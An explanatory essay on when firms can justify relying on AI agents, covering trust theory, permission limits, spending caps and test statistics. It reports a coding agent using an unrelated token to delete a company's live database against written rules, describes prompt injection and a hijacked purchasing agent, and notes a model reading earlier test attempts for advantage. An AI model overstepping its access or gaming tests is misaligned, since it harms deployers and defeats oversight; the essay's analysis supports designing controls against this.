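# Whether firms can trust the AI systems they deploy, and what oversight would justify that trust

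## What it means for a firm to trust an AI system

A firm trusts an AI system when it is willing to let the system's output take effect without a person checking every item. Firms now face this choice daily because they give AI systems work that staff used to do, such as changing software, dealing with customers and placing trades. Research on the subject grew out of two older fields, the study of trust between people at work and the study of how operators use automatic machinery such as autopilots. Philosophers also disagree about whether anyone can trust a machine at all.

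Usually one firm, the developer, trains the model underlying an AI system, and another, the deployer, uses the system in its own business. When the system makes a mistake, the deployer's customers and finances suffer first, although the deployer usually cannot inspect the model's internals.

### What the firm puts to work

A hypothetical online retailer wants an AI system to handle refund requests. It rents a large language model, a program that a developer has trained on huge amounts of text to produce text in response to text. The retailer then writes its own instructions, perhaps a page long, which accompany every request ("refund unopened goods within 30 days; pass anything else to a person"). It supplies data, such as order records, and connects tools, which are functions in its own software that look up an order or send money to a customer's card. It also sets permissions, which determine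 what the system may do with those tools, such as issue refunds of up to $500 each.

The payment tool turns the retailer's chatbot into an AI agent, which is an AI system that takes actions through software tools. Without the tool, the chatbot can explain the refund policy, but a member of staff has to issue the refund. Levin and Downes, in *Can AI Agents Be Trusted?*, describe an agent as a layer of programming on top of a language model that lets it gather data, make decisions, act, and adapt to the results. The agent works in a loop. The surrounding software sends the model the customer's message, the instructions and a list of tools. The model produces text that names a tool and fills in the details, such as a request to look up a certain order. The software runs the tool, adds the result to the text and sends everything back, repeating these steps until the model produces a final answer.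 Ordinary code accesses the retailer's bank account based on the model's text, so the model has no direct access to it.

The same model can run in a chatbot or an agent, but its mistakes have different consequences in each. A chatbot gives its wrong answer to a reader, who may or may not act on it, though the firm can still lose money if a customer holds it to that answer. When an agent issues a wrong refund, the money leaves the account before anyone sees the mistake. The firm is therefore trusting the whole system, including the model's instructions and tools. Even excellent test results from the developer cover only the model, so a retailer that rewrites the instructions or adds a tool has a system that nobody has tested yet.

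### Why the usual grounds for trust carry over badly

A firm trusts its payroll program because the same input gives the same output. A test that the program passed in March is still valid in June unless somebody has changed the code, which the firm will normally know about. Language models are less consistent. They usually generate text by drawing each small piece at random from the likely continuations, so the same request can get a different answer on a second try, and a slight rewording can also change the answer. One correct answer therefore shows that the system can handle a case, but not that it will do so reliably. The developer may also update or retire the model on a timetable that the firm does not control.

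A firm has different grounds for trusting an employee. It checks references, watches the employee's first few weeks of work, and then relies on the threat of dismissal or prosecution to deter misconduct. A firm can switch off an AI agent, but it cannot count on the threat of shutdown to keep the agent honest in the same way.

Clerks also tend to make mistakes separately. If one misreads the returns policy, the others usually don't, and a colleague eventually notices. Copies of one model running on the same instructions share the same weaknesses, and they work fast. Suppose the retailer's agent handles 2,000 requests a day for a hundred days and gets 1% of them wrong. That 1% is its failure rate, the share of tasks in which the system does something the firm counts as a failure. The 2,000 errors might be spread evenly, at 20 a day. But the agent would have the same failure rate if it made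 no errors for 99 days and then got every request wrong on the hundredth, after a model update or a badly worded policy change. In that case, a test on any of the first 99 days would have found no errors.

### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

The most widely used definition of trust comes from management research. In *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) define it as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the other party will do something that matters to the truster, whether or not the truster can monitor or control them. They attribute trustworthiness to ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is competence in a particular domain. Benevolence is wanting to do good to the truster, apart from any profit motive. Integrity is keeping to principles that the truster finds acceptable.

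People who are good at one task may not be good at another. An employee trusted with technical analysis may be the wrong person to send to an important customer, so Mayer and colleagues think the question "do you trust them?" should specify what they are being trusted to do. They also separate trust from predictability. If a boss always punishes people who bring bad news, employees can predict his reaction, but they don't trust him with bad news.

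They also observe that strong controls can stop trust from developing, because onlookers may attribute good conduct to the controls. Something similar happens when a clerk approves each refund before the AI agent pays it. A clean record then reflects both the agent's decisions and the clerk's, and unless the retailer also counts the refunds the clerk rejected, it has learned little about how the agent would do alone.

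The standard account of trust in machines is Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004). It defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that a person or machine will help someone achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they stand to lose. Reliance is a behaviour, the act of using the machine. Operators may trust an automatic controller but have no time to engage it, and people may rely on a system they distrust because they have no alternative. Counting how often staff follow a system's advice can mislead even as a measure of reliance, as *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) points out, because staff may have reached the same answer themselves.

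Lee and See adapt the three human qualities to automation. Ability becomes performance, meaning what the system does and how reliably it does it. Integrity becomes process, meaning whether the way the system works suits the situation. Benevolence becomes purpose, meaning why the designers built the system and whether the operator is using it for that reason. They note that a machine has no intentions of its own but embodies those of its designers.

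For a rented language model, two of these supports are weak. A general-purpose model was not built specifically for refunds, so its purpose gives the retailer little basis for trust. Its process is largely opaque, and philosophers disagree about how much that matters. In *AI, Trust and Reliability*, Robertson (2025) examines a dispute between Baron, who holds that people can properly trust an unexplainable system if they have a sound inductive basis, and Fan, who thinks opacity rules this out. Robertson finds Baron's case stronger than Fan allows. If Robertson is right, a firm may base its trust on a track record, but only while the system and its work stay close to what they were when the record was made.

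Calibrated trust rises and falls with the system's actual reliability. Trusting a system more than its capabilities warrant is overtrust, and trusting it less is distrust. Lee and See describe a harmful case of each. When the automated navigation on the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. In the other case, paper-mill operators rejected automatic controllers and lost much of their benefit. Good calibration also requires trust to be specific to a task and a time. The retailer's staff might trust the agent with lost parcels but not with damaged goods, and they ought to trust it less in the week after a model update than in the week before.

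Trustworthiness, by contrast, is a property of the system rather than of the people who use it. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) ties it to a "contract", an explicit statement of what the system will do, and counts trust as warranted when the system's ability to keep that contract causes the trust. This approach is useful because it requires a firm to write the contract down. For example, "pays refunds outside the policy in at most one case per thousand" is a contract, but "handles refunds well" is too vague to be one.

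The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Trust* distinguishes justified trust, which rests on good evidence, from well-grounded trust, which is trust in something that really is trustworthy. Good evidence can be misleading, so a firm can do everything right and still be let down. It can therefore aim directly only at justified trust. A firm's trust is justified only if it relies on the system no more than is supported by the evidence about the system's behaviour and the limits on the damage the system can do.

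### Whether anyone can trust a machine

*In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) argues that people can rely on AI but cannot trust it. On Ryan's reading, every major theory of trust requires confidence in the other party, belief in its competence, and vulnerability to what it does, and AI can meet these conditions. But some theories also require the trusted party to act from goodwill, and others require it to act from a commitment and to be open to blame if it breaks that commitment. AI meets neither requirement. A theory that drops these requirements and requires only a rational prediction describes what Ryan calls reliance, the attitude people have to a lift. The test for telling trust from reliance, which goes back to the philosopher Annette Baier, is whether a failure can be a betrayal, as when a friend gives away a secret, or only a disappointment, as when a lift stops working. Ryan also worries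 that calling AI trustworthy diverts responsibility from the people who develop and use it.

Simion and Kelp (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, reply that goodwill and good character are tests of trustworthiness made for humans. They argue that a thing is trustworthy to the degree that it is disposed to meet its obligations, and that an artefact's obligations come from its function. They imagine a cancer-detection system whose flawed design leaves it unable to recognise the simplest tumours. Although it works exactly as designed, it is less trustworthy than a system that can recognise them, because its function is to detect tumours.

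Nguyen's *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* starts from how people behave. A climber who trusts a rope has stopped wondering whether it will hold, and people trust their phones and the ground in the same way. Ferrario's *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) defines trust as a measurable property of reliance, which is high when people get good results from a system with little monitoring. Ferrario sees no end to the wider dispute over trust in AI.

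The answer matters less to a firm than the length of the argument suggests. None of the positions gives the retailer a reason to test less. On Ryan's view, the firm should give no weight to signs of benevolence, such as a courteous manner or the agent's own assurance that it has the customer's interests at heart. On Simion and Kelp's view, the job determines what counts as a failure, so "it worked as the supplier specified" is no defence. According to Nguyen and Ferrario, the firm is deciding how much checking to give up. A firm can accept all three points and still use the word "trust", provided nobody uses it to shift the blame.

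That proviso may be harder to keep than it looks. Lee and See describe an experiment in which people ran a semi-automatic pasteurisation plant and could hand over control of a pump. Some could hand it to an automatic controller, while others thought they were handing it to another operator but were using the same controller. Trust was more closely related to the decision to delegate when people knew they were dealing with a machine. One explanation is that they still felt finally responsible, whereas they would have shared responsibility with a colleague. An agent that converses like a colleague might weaken that feeling, though the experiment did not test this.

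### Four questions for justified trust

*Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents* (2026) draws on Mayer and on Lee and See to argue that trust in coding agents depends on who relies on them, under what conditions, and what happens when they fail. For a deployer, this means trust depends on how often the system fails, how much damage a failure can do, whether somebody will notice in time, and who can stop the system and answer for what it did.

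The answers multiply, at least for routine errors:

expected loss = actions per day × failure rate × cost per failure × days until someone stops it

Suppose the retailer's average refund is $40 and every failure is a refund it should not have paid. At 2,000 requests a day and a failure rate of 1%, the agent wastes $800 a day. If the accounts department reconciles refunds once a week, the retailer loses about $5,600 between checks. Whether that loss is tolerable depends partly on how often the retailer's own clerks would make the same mistake, which it can't judge if it has never measured their error rate.

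The average is a poor guide to what could happen on a bad day. If customers discover wording that gets any claim approved, the only remaining limit is the agent's permission to refund up to $500 per claim. At 2,000 refunds a day, the retailer could lose $1 million a day, or $7 million by the weekly reconciliation. A $100,000 cap on total daily refunds would leave room for ordinary business, which cannot average more than $80,000 a day even if the agent grants every request. Adding a check every morning would limit the worst-case loss to roughly one day's cap. These controls don't make the agent more reliable, but they let the retailer justify relying on it with much weaker evidence about its failure rate.

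Some failures are harder to notice than others. Wrong payments show up in the retailer's accounts, but a customer wrongly refused $40 may shop elsewhere instead of complaining, and the refusal makes the accounts look slightly better. The retailer would have to reread a sample of refused claims to find these errors.

To stop the agent, someone on duty at the weekend needs the authority and the means to switch off the payment tool, which turns the agent back into a chatbot. Enough staff also have to be available to take over the refunds. The retailer needs a named manager who answers for the agent's decisions. Customers deal with the retailer, whatever the terms of its contract with the developer, and on Ryan's argument neither company is excused because the agent made a decision independently.

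## Deciding what the system may do and how much damage it could cause

The most the refund agent could lose in a day depends on its permissions. The retailer sets these itself, and can do so before it knows how often the agent fails. To set them well, the retailer needs to know everything the agent could do, which is usually more than anyone has asked it to do.

### Listing and sorting the actions

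The list should include everything the agent's access allows, even actions outside its job. If the key that lets the refund agent pay customers also lets it pay suppliers, then paying suppliers goes on the list, although nobody wants the agent to do it. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance for firms from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), calls this range of permitted actions the agent's action-space. An agent that works through a web browser has the longest list, because it can do almost anything a person could do at the same screen.

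The retailer can then sort the list by how hard a mistake would be to undo:

| Kind of action | In the refund example | What a mistake costs |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | Looking up an order | Nothing changes, but private data may leak |
| Proposing | Drafting a refund for a clerk to issue | The clerk's time, or a bad payment if the clerk misses the error |
| Acting reversibly | Putting a return on hold | The work of undoing it, if somebody notices in time |
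| Acting irreversibly | Sending money to a card, emailing a customer, erasing a record | The whole loss |

Reading is riskier than its place in the table suggests. In an attack called prompt injection, someone hides instructions in an email or web page, and a language model that reads it may follow them as if they came from the firm. IMDA therefore counts an agent's access to outside systems twice, once because it increases the possible damage, since the agent may send private data out, and once because it makes failure more likely, since strangers can plant text where the agent will find it.

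Whether an action is reversible can depend on whom it affects. In August the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's electronic intelligence and cyber-security agency, described an agent that removed another customer from a waiting list while completing its user's task. The user had not approved the removal and the agent could not reverse it. A firm classifying the agent's actions beforehand might well have listed "change a booking" as reversible, thinking of the user's own booking. It is safer to classify each action by the worst use the agent could make of it.

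### Five limits and their price

Least privilege is the rule that a person or program should get only the access its task requires. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and its counterparts in the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, describes a hypothetical firm that ignores this rule. The firm gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finance systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only at launch. Attackers later break into a minor tool that the agent uses, then use the agent's access to alter contracts and approve payments. Because everything happens under the name of a trusted agent, the records look normal and nobody gets an alert.

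The agent's tools have to enforce these limits, because an instruction to the agent only makes a violation less likely. If the payment tool rejects anything over $500, a refund agent can't make a larger payment, whatever text the model produces. The tool also has to check the permission on every request, since an attacker can exploit an approval that the software stored at start-up and never rechecked.

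A drawback of least privilege is that staff can only work out the minimum access for cases they foresee. If they didn't foresee a customer wanting a refund split between two cards, the agent won't have permission to do it, and a clerk will have to take over. IMDA suggests that a coding assistant may not need to search the web if it already has up-to-date software manuals, but then somebody has to keep the manuals up to date.

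Each agent should also have its own credentials, the keys or tokens that a program presents to prove its identity. If five agents share one key, the firm cannot tell from the logs which of them made a payment, and it cannot cut off one without stopping the other four. IMDA adds a rule of thumb that people should not be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves. PwC's *AI agents as workforce counterparts* (2026) recommends credentials that expire, so that an agent does not keep its access after the employee it served has left. The consultancy also recommends that an agent taking on part of another agent's task work only within its own permissions.

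This takes administrative work, and the available tools are poorly suited to it. As IMDA points out, most identity systems assume fixed permissions and one person per account, but an agent may work for several people with different rights or start other agents.

Spending caps are simpler. The retailer can cap a single refund, the day's total, or both, much as trading firms limit the size of orders. But caps can delay legitimate refunds on unusual days. If the retailer recalls a faulty kettle, thousands of claims arrive at once, the agent hits its daily cap by mid-morning, and customers wait until a manager raises it.

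A test environment is a copy of the firm's systems where mistakes affect no customers. It protects the live systems only if the agent working in the copy has no credentials for them. The firm has to pay for this second set of systems, and because the copy never quite matches the live systems, some faults appear only after launch.

Backups help only if the agent cannot reach them, so they should be stored under a different account whose credentials the agent never sees. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners similarly advise that agents should not be able to alter activity logs. Separate backups take storage and some effort, and restoring one loses whatever happened since the last copy. Backups also cannot recover money or emails that have already been sent.

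### What a cap is worth

Suppose a smaller retailer's agent handles 10,000 refunds a month and saves $4 of staff time on each, or $40,000 in total. It gets 0.5% of them wrong, and each of those 50 errors costs $300, counting the money lost, the staff time to sort it out and some lost business. The errors cost $15,000 a month, so the agent's net saving is $25,000.

Now suppose that each action also carries a 1-in-100,000 chance of a $5 million loss. Perhaps the payment tool can refund a whole list of orders at once, and one day the agent passes it the list of everything the firm sold last year. With 10,000 actions a month, the firm should expect a tenth of such an event each month:

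10,000 actions × 1/100,000 × $5,000,000 = $500,000 a month

If the payment system refuses to pay out more than $10,000 in any one event, the same sum gives $1,000.

| Per month | Ordinary errors only | With the rare event | With the rare event and a cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff time saved | $40,000 | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| Cost of ordinary errors | $15,000 | $15,000 | $15,000 |
| Expected cost of the rare event | – | $500,000 | $1,000 |
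| Net value of the agent | $25,000 | –$475,000 | $24,000 |

Eliminating the agent's ordinary errors would save the firm another $15,000 a month, while the cap saves $499,000. A firm that spends its whole budget on improving average accuracy may be working on the much smaller of its two problems.

The 1 in 100,000 chance is a guess, and it is the least reliable number in the calculation. If the true chance is ten times lower, the uncapped event costs an average of $50,000 a month, and if it is ten times higher, $5 million. The firm will not soon learn the true chance from its own experience, because even at 1 in 100,000, about nine months in ten pass without incident.

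It is more useful to ask how rare the event would have to be for the agent to break even. Without the cap, the expected loss stays below the $25,000 benefit only if the chance of the event is under 1 in 2 million per action. At 10,000 refunds a month, the firm would need more than 16 years to process 2 million. With the cap, the agent breaks even at 1 in 4,000, and a few months of records would give some evidence of whether the event is rarer than that. So the cap reduces the loss and also gives the firm a break-even rate it can check.

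The calculation misleads in other ways too. The $500,000 monthly cost is an average of many months that cost nothing and an occasional month that costs $5 million. A loss that large might bankrupt a small company, so the average understates how much the risk should concern the owners. The calculation also treats events as independent, but many customers could use the same trick on the same day, so the firm needs a daily cap as well as a cap per event. It covers only the disasters that somebody listed, and a cap on payments doesn't protect against a leak of customer records. IMDA accepts that some risk will always remain after the firm has set its limits, and leaves the firm to judge whether that risk is tolerable.

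### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental businesses use to manage their reservations, payments and vehicles. On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in the company's staging environment, its copy for testing changes, when it ran into a credential mismatch. Crane, the company's founder, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent then looked for a token, found one in an unrelated file, and used it to send one command to Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's data. The command deleted the storage volume holding the live database in nine seconds, though nobody had asked for a deletion. Aquino (2026) reports in *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* that Crane watched it happen from his computer.

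The next morning, people arrived to collect rental cars and the rental firms had no record of them. The newest backup Crane could find was three months old. He restored it and spent the day helping customers rebuild later bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. Euronews' *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (2026) reported that the outage lasted more than 30 hours. Crane published his account before anyone knew whether the data would be recovered. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reported that by 30 April both Crane and Railway had confirmed that the data was restored.

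Written rules prohibited the agent from doing this. When Crane later asked it for an explanation, it produced a long confession that quoted an instruction never to run destructive commands unless the user requested them. The model composed the confession after the event, so it is poor evidence of why the agent sent the command. But Crane says the quoted rules match Cursor's documented instructions and his own project's, so the prohibition was in place and did not stop the agent. He concludes that instructions to a model are only advisory, and that the systems that carry out its commands must enforce the limits.

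The deletion was possible partly because the agent could read a file containing an access token. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it gave control of the company's entire Railway account, including the ability to delete live data. The volume had the same name in staging and in the live system, as Aquino notes, so little in the command showed that it would affect more than staging. Railway's API then ran the command immediately, without requiring confirmation.

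Crane and Railway give different accounts of the tokens and the backups. Crane writes that Railway's tokens could not be narrowed at all. Railway's Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, replies that customers could already create tokens for a single project or environment, but concedes that the choice was not obvious when creating a token. Crane says the backups sat in the same volume as the data and disappeared with it. Abdelwahab says that Railway keeps further copies offsite in case of disaster, and that the deletion made the backups look unavailable in the customer's dashboard.

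A token that worked only in staging would have prevented the deletion, because Railway would have refused a command aimed at the live volume. But Crane might not have had such a token even if he had chosen carefully. He needed a token that could manage domains, and the project tokens that Abdelwahab describes restrict where a token works, not which actions it allows. If the domains belonged to the live service, a token that could manage them might still have been able to delete the live data.

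Only a delay on deletions would have prevented the loss no matter which token the agent found. Railway gave people 48 hours to undo the deletion of a volume through its dashboard, but a deletion sent by software, as the agent's was, could not be undone. With the delay in place, Crane, who saw the deletion happen, could have reversed it before most of his customers noticed. Railway extended the 48-hour window to commands from software that same week.

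PocketOS could not have added that delay itself, but it could have kept any token with power over live data out of files that the agent could read. It could also have kept a recent copy of the database with another company. It would then have lost only the changes made since the last copy, though customers would still have had to wait for the restoration.

### How many firms have set limits

The most widely quoted figure comes from Deloitte's *State of AI* (2026). Deloitte surveyed 3,235 senior leaders in 24 countries in August and September 2025, and 21% said their company had a mature model for governing autonomous agents. In a later article, Deloitte wrote that the rest, approximately 80% of organisations, lack mature governance, such as clear boundaries on which decisions an agent may make alone, live monitoring, and records of everything an agent does.

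The figure is rough, because the leaders graded their own companies and may have understood "mature" differently. Every company in the sample already used AI daily, so the result does not describe firms in general. Deloitte also has a commercial interest in the result, since it sells advice on AI governance. Only 23% of the companies were using agents even moderately in 2025, so many of those without mature governance had few agents to govern. Still, 74% of the leaders expected at least moderate use within two years, which would give many more companies agents to govern. One AI leader interviewed for the same study had discovered that the company had no clear inventory of the AI tools it was running, and without one a company cannot list what its agents may do.

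Other surveys measure adoption and confidence more than control. Aquino, writing for IBM, cites a 2026 report from IBM's research institute, which found that 55% of organisations were developing or deploying a way of operating built around agents. PwC found that 85% of its US respondents had confidence in agents doing at least one of their daily tasks. Both companies do business in this market. None of these figures shows how many firms use spending caps, narrow tokens or backups that an agent can't reach, so the share of firms that could suffer a loss like PocketOS's is unknown.

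### When limits defeat the purpose

Tight limits on an AI agent can defeat its purpose, according to PwC, which itself recommends many controls. Companies typically confine each agent to a fixed set of applications and data, which prevents leaks and makes the agent more predictable. But the most valuable work often requires access to more than one set. An agent that needs both finance figures and staffing records can reach only one of them, so employees have to move information between agents by hand, and the company loses much of the time it hoped to save. PwC expects rigid limits to hold firms back more as agents take on more complex work.

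The objection applies to some limits much more than others. The $10,000 cap places almost no burden on the smaller retailer, because no ordinary refund comes near it. A 48-hour delay on deleting a database would rarely inconvenience anyone. Limits like these rarely affect normal use and take effect well before the damage could ruin the firm, so a firm gives up very little by adopting them. It gives up more by restricting what an agent may read, since it is hard to know in advance which information will be useful.

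The usual advice for the expensive limits is to start tight and loosen them in stages. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend expanding agents' access and independence gradually, using continuous evaluation to decide when to extend them and when to cut them back after failures. The first retailer's agent might begin by drafting refunds that clerks issue. It could then pay claims of up to $50 on its own, with a daily cap of $5,000, and later move to the $500 limit and $100,000 cap. The cap limits what the retailer can lose in payments each day while it learns how the agent behaves. Deloitte reports that the companies having most success with agents start with lower-risk uses and expand deliberately, although cautious companies may also be better run in other ways.

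PwC proposes temporary access for work that crosses departments. For example, an agent gets a token for the finance data when a project starts, and the token expires when the project ends. The firm can then grant wide access for a week without making it permanent.

Widening access in stages only partly answers the objection. A good record on $50 refunds is limited evidence about $500 ones, partly because larger payments attract more determined fraud. Access also tends to grow, because each extension solves someone's immediate problem and removing old permissions doesn't make anyone's work easier. That is how the purchasing agent in the joint guidance could keep powers that no one had reviewed since launch. Expiry dates help because the agent loses a permission unless a manager gives a reason to renew it.

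Some work should perhaps never reach the later stages. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise firms to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and to consider first whether they could simplify or drop a repetitive process instead. That is stricter than PwC's position, and a firm that followed it would forgo many of the uses PwC has in mind. A firm can use the break-even sum to choose between the two positions for a particular job. If it can cap the loss at a level where its own records can show whether the agent is worth its cost, it has grounds to widen access. If it can't, as with an irreversible leak of medical records, the agent can still read a restricted set of files and draft proposals for a person to carry out.

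## Testing before deployment and what a good result proves

A firm can learn a lot about an AI agent before any money depends on it by giving the agent cases with known answers and counting its mistakes. But passing such a test doesn't guarantee that the agent will work once deployed. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports a survey in which 61% of respondents whose firms test before deployment said that a system had passed and then failed in front of customers within the past year. Some of those tests were probably poor, but even a perfect score on a good test supports only a limited claim, and a firm can calculate the limit.

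### Building the test

The retailer first has to decide what counts as a failure. Its contract, "pays refunds outside the policy in at most one case per thousand", covers wrong payments but not wrongly refused refunds, disclosures of private data, or correct refunds that the agent pays without checking who is asking. These failures cost different amounts, so the retailer should define and count each one separately. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, proposes that two experts working separately should reach the same verdict on any test case. If two senior clerks disagree about whether opened headphones qualify for a refund, the policy is unclear, and the agent's score on that case is weak evidence of whether it follows the policy.

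Anthropic suggests starting with 20 to 50 simple cases based on real failures, because early changes to an agent tend to have large effects that a small test can detect. These cases are enough to reject a bad version but far too few to estimate a failure rate. To estimate the rate, the retailer needs a random sample of past requests, including routine ones. The retailer removes customers' personal details, restores the order records to their state on the day of each request, and has a clerk write down the right answer. The sample must include claims that the agent should refuse, because otherwise an agent that paid every claim would get a perfect score.

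The retailer then runs the whole system, including its own instructions and tools, several times on each case. Every run should start from a clean copy of the test environment. In some of Anthropic's internal tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the records of earlier attempts. Data left over from earlier runs can also lower the score, for example if the agent correctly refuses a refund because the previous run already paid it.

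Hostile and unusual cases belong in a separate test set, because a random sample of a few thousand requests may contain none. The retailer might plant instructions in the notes field of an order, have a tester pose as a manager, or make the payment tool time out after paying, so that retrying without checking would pay twice. The score on this set doesn't estimate how often the system will fail in use, because attackers don't pick their wording at random. An attacker who finds a trick that works will use it every day, so even one success in a thousand hostile attempts is a flaw that needs fixing.

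### Scoring the runs

Ordinary code can do much of the marking. After each run, it checks the test database for a payment, its amount and its recipient. It ignores the agent's closing message, where the agent may promise a refund that it never issued. Anthropic recommends such fixed checks where the task allows, because they are fast and cheap and give the same result every time.

Fixed checks can still be wrong. Claude Opus 4.5 initially scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a public test set, partly because the grader rejected "96.12" where the answer key had 96.124991. After researchers fixed several such faults and ran the model in less restrictive software, it scored 95%. Answer keys contain errors too. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) found that the reference answers to 16 of 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a widely used test of expert knowledge, were incorrect or physically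 impossible.

A fixed check can also pass a bad run. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, planted errors in correct records of AI agents working with electronic health records, producing 416 faulty runs. The benchmark's own grader accepted all 38 runs in which the agent skipped a laboratory check. This complicates Anthropic's advice to grade what an agent produces rather than the path it takes, which aims to avoid penalising good solutions that nobody anticipated. The advice works for steps that are only a means to an end, but a step the firm requires for its own sake needs its own check. Anthropic's sample test for a refund agent includes such a check, confirming that the agent verified the customer's identity.

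Some qualities, such as whether the agent explained a refusal clearly, are hard to check with code, so firms often use a second language model to grade them against a list of criteria. A grader's detection rate is the share of failures it catches, and its false alarm rate is the share of correct runs it wrongly flags. Both depend heavily on what information the grader is given. When Ghafouri gave six models only the agent's final answer, they could not detect errors that left the answer unchanged, yet they flagged 56% of the correct runs. Access to the clinical evidence made them significantly more reliable. Adding the agent's reasoning did not help overall, and it made the graders worse at detecting misreported clinical values. The best arrangement, which combined model graders with a rule-based checker that had access to the full patient record, caught 97% of the planted errors.

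A grader's reliability also depends on the model it runs on. In *trajectory-judge* (2026), a grader that was given only outcomes raised false alarms on 33% of clean runs. A grader that examined each step raised none when it ran on a model with 14 billion parameters, but flagged every clean run when it ran on one with 8 billion. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) describes the opposite error, in which models gave too much credit to mathematical solutions that looked plausible or reached the correct answer, sometimes after identifying the mistake that should have lowered the score.

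Adding graders has limited benefit because they tend to make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 84 errors that one grading model had made with high confidence. The median verdict of three language models repeated 73 of them.

*TuringSpace* (2026) reports a better result. Claude Opus 5.5 sorted 380 failures on interactive puzzles by cause, and its labels matched a human's on 90.3% of them. But it had the screenshots, the result of a fixed check and a way to replay each attempt. It was also given only attempts already known to have failed, whereas a firm's grader has the harder job of finding the failures.

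Even when a grader notices a failure, the firm may not act on it. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) compared the built-in model grader of their own company's food and drink ordering agent with a thorough human review. In one batch, the release gate, the automatic check that could block a version, caught 2 of the 9 recurring problems that people found. In another batch of 100 conversations, it caught none of 23 defects. The grader had noted a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations. But its scoring form had no category for mistakes such as a wrong shopping cart, so it filed nearly all of them under "brand voice", and the gate did not use the form. This is one company's system, and other firms may have connected their graders to their release gates properly. A firm can easily check by feeding its pipeline a run with an obvious error and seeing whether the release stops.

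Human marking is the usual standard for judging the other two methods, although people miss things too. *EduPanel* (2026) planted errors in an AI grader's assessments of teaching videos and found that experts caught 44% of them and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct assessments. For refunds, it makes sense to use fixed checks for the money and a model for the conversation, and to have clerks mark a random sample of runs without seeing the model's verdicts. The sample must include runs that the model passed, because these include any failures it missed. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that a grader's error rate on one agent's work does not in general carry over to another's, so the retailer should repeat this comparison when it changes the agent.

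### Being right once and being right every time

Running each test case several times shows how consistent the agent is. Developers often report whether a model solves a problem at least once in several attempts, which suits a programmer who can discard the failed attempts but not a customer who gets only one. In an example from Anthropic, an agent that succeeds in 75% of trials has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in three tries, but only a 42% chance of succeeding in all three (0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75).

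*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured this gap on questions that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. It tested 18 models on 544 questions, arranged in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when a model had to be right across repeated tries and all the variants in a family. For every family, they could produce a right answer within a few attempts, so they had the ability but used it unreliably.

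The researchers built the exam from questions that at least one of five models had already got wrong, and errors in visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers, so these percentages are a poor guide to performance on refunds. The gap between the scores matters more, because a retailer that tried each case once would see only the single-try score.

Repeated runs also help the retailer decide how to handle an agent's failures. Two agents might each get 1% of runs wrong. One fails every time on the 1% of cases that involve gift cards, so the retailer can route those cases to a clerk. The other fails occasionally on any kind of case, so no routing rule will help, and the retailer needs to check every payment or limit how much each mistake can cost.

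### What a clean test proves

An agent that gets through 1,000 trials without a failure could still have a failure rate above zero. If its true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, its chance of passing n in a row is (1 − p)^n. An agent that fails 1% of the time would pass all 1,000 about once in 23,000 attempts, so a clean test practically rules out a rate that high. But an agent that fails 0.1% of the time would pass all 1,000 in 37% of attempts, so the test doesn't rule out that rate.

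Statisticians usually draw the line at the rate that would produce a clean test only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is about 3/n

If a system passes all n trials in a test, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. For 1,000 trials without a failure, that limit is about 0.3%. A system with a perfect score on that test could therefore still fail about six times a day if it handles 2,000 requests a day.

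| Upper limit the retailer wants to show | Clean trials needed | Time to receive that many requests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | A few hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | A day and a half |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 15 days |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 150 days |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | About 4 years |

The retailer's contract allows one wrong payment per thousand, so supporting that claim takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. If the agent fails once, the limit rises to about 4.7/n, and the retailer needs roughly 4,700 trials. Running the agent 300,000 times may be affordable, but somebody also has to establish the right answers, which would take a clerk 10,000 hours at two minutes a case.

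The limit holds only if the grader catches every failure. If it catches only half, the limit doubles to 0.6% after 1,000 apparently clean trials, or 12 failures a day. If it catches none, as in the second batch that Zhang and colleagues reviewed, a clean result sets no limit on the failure rate.

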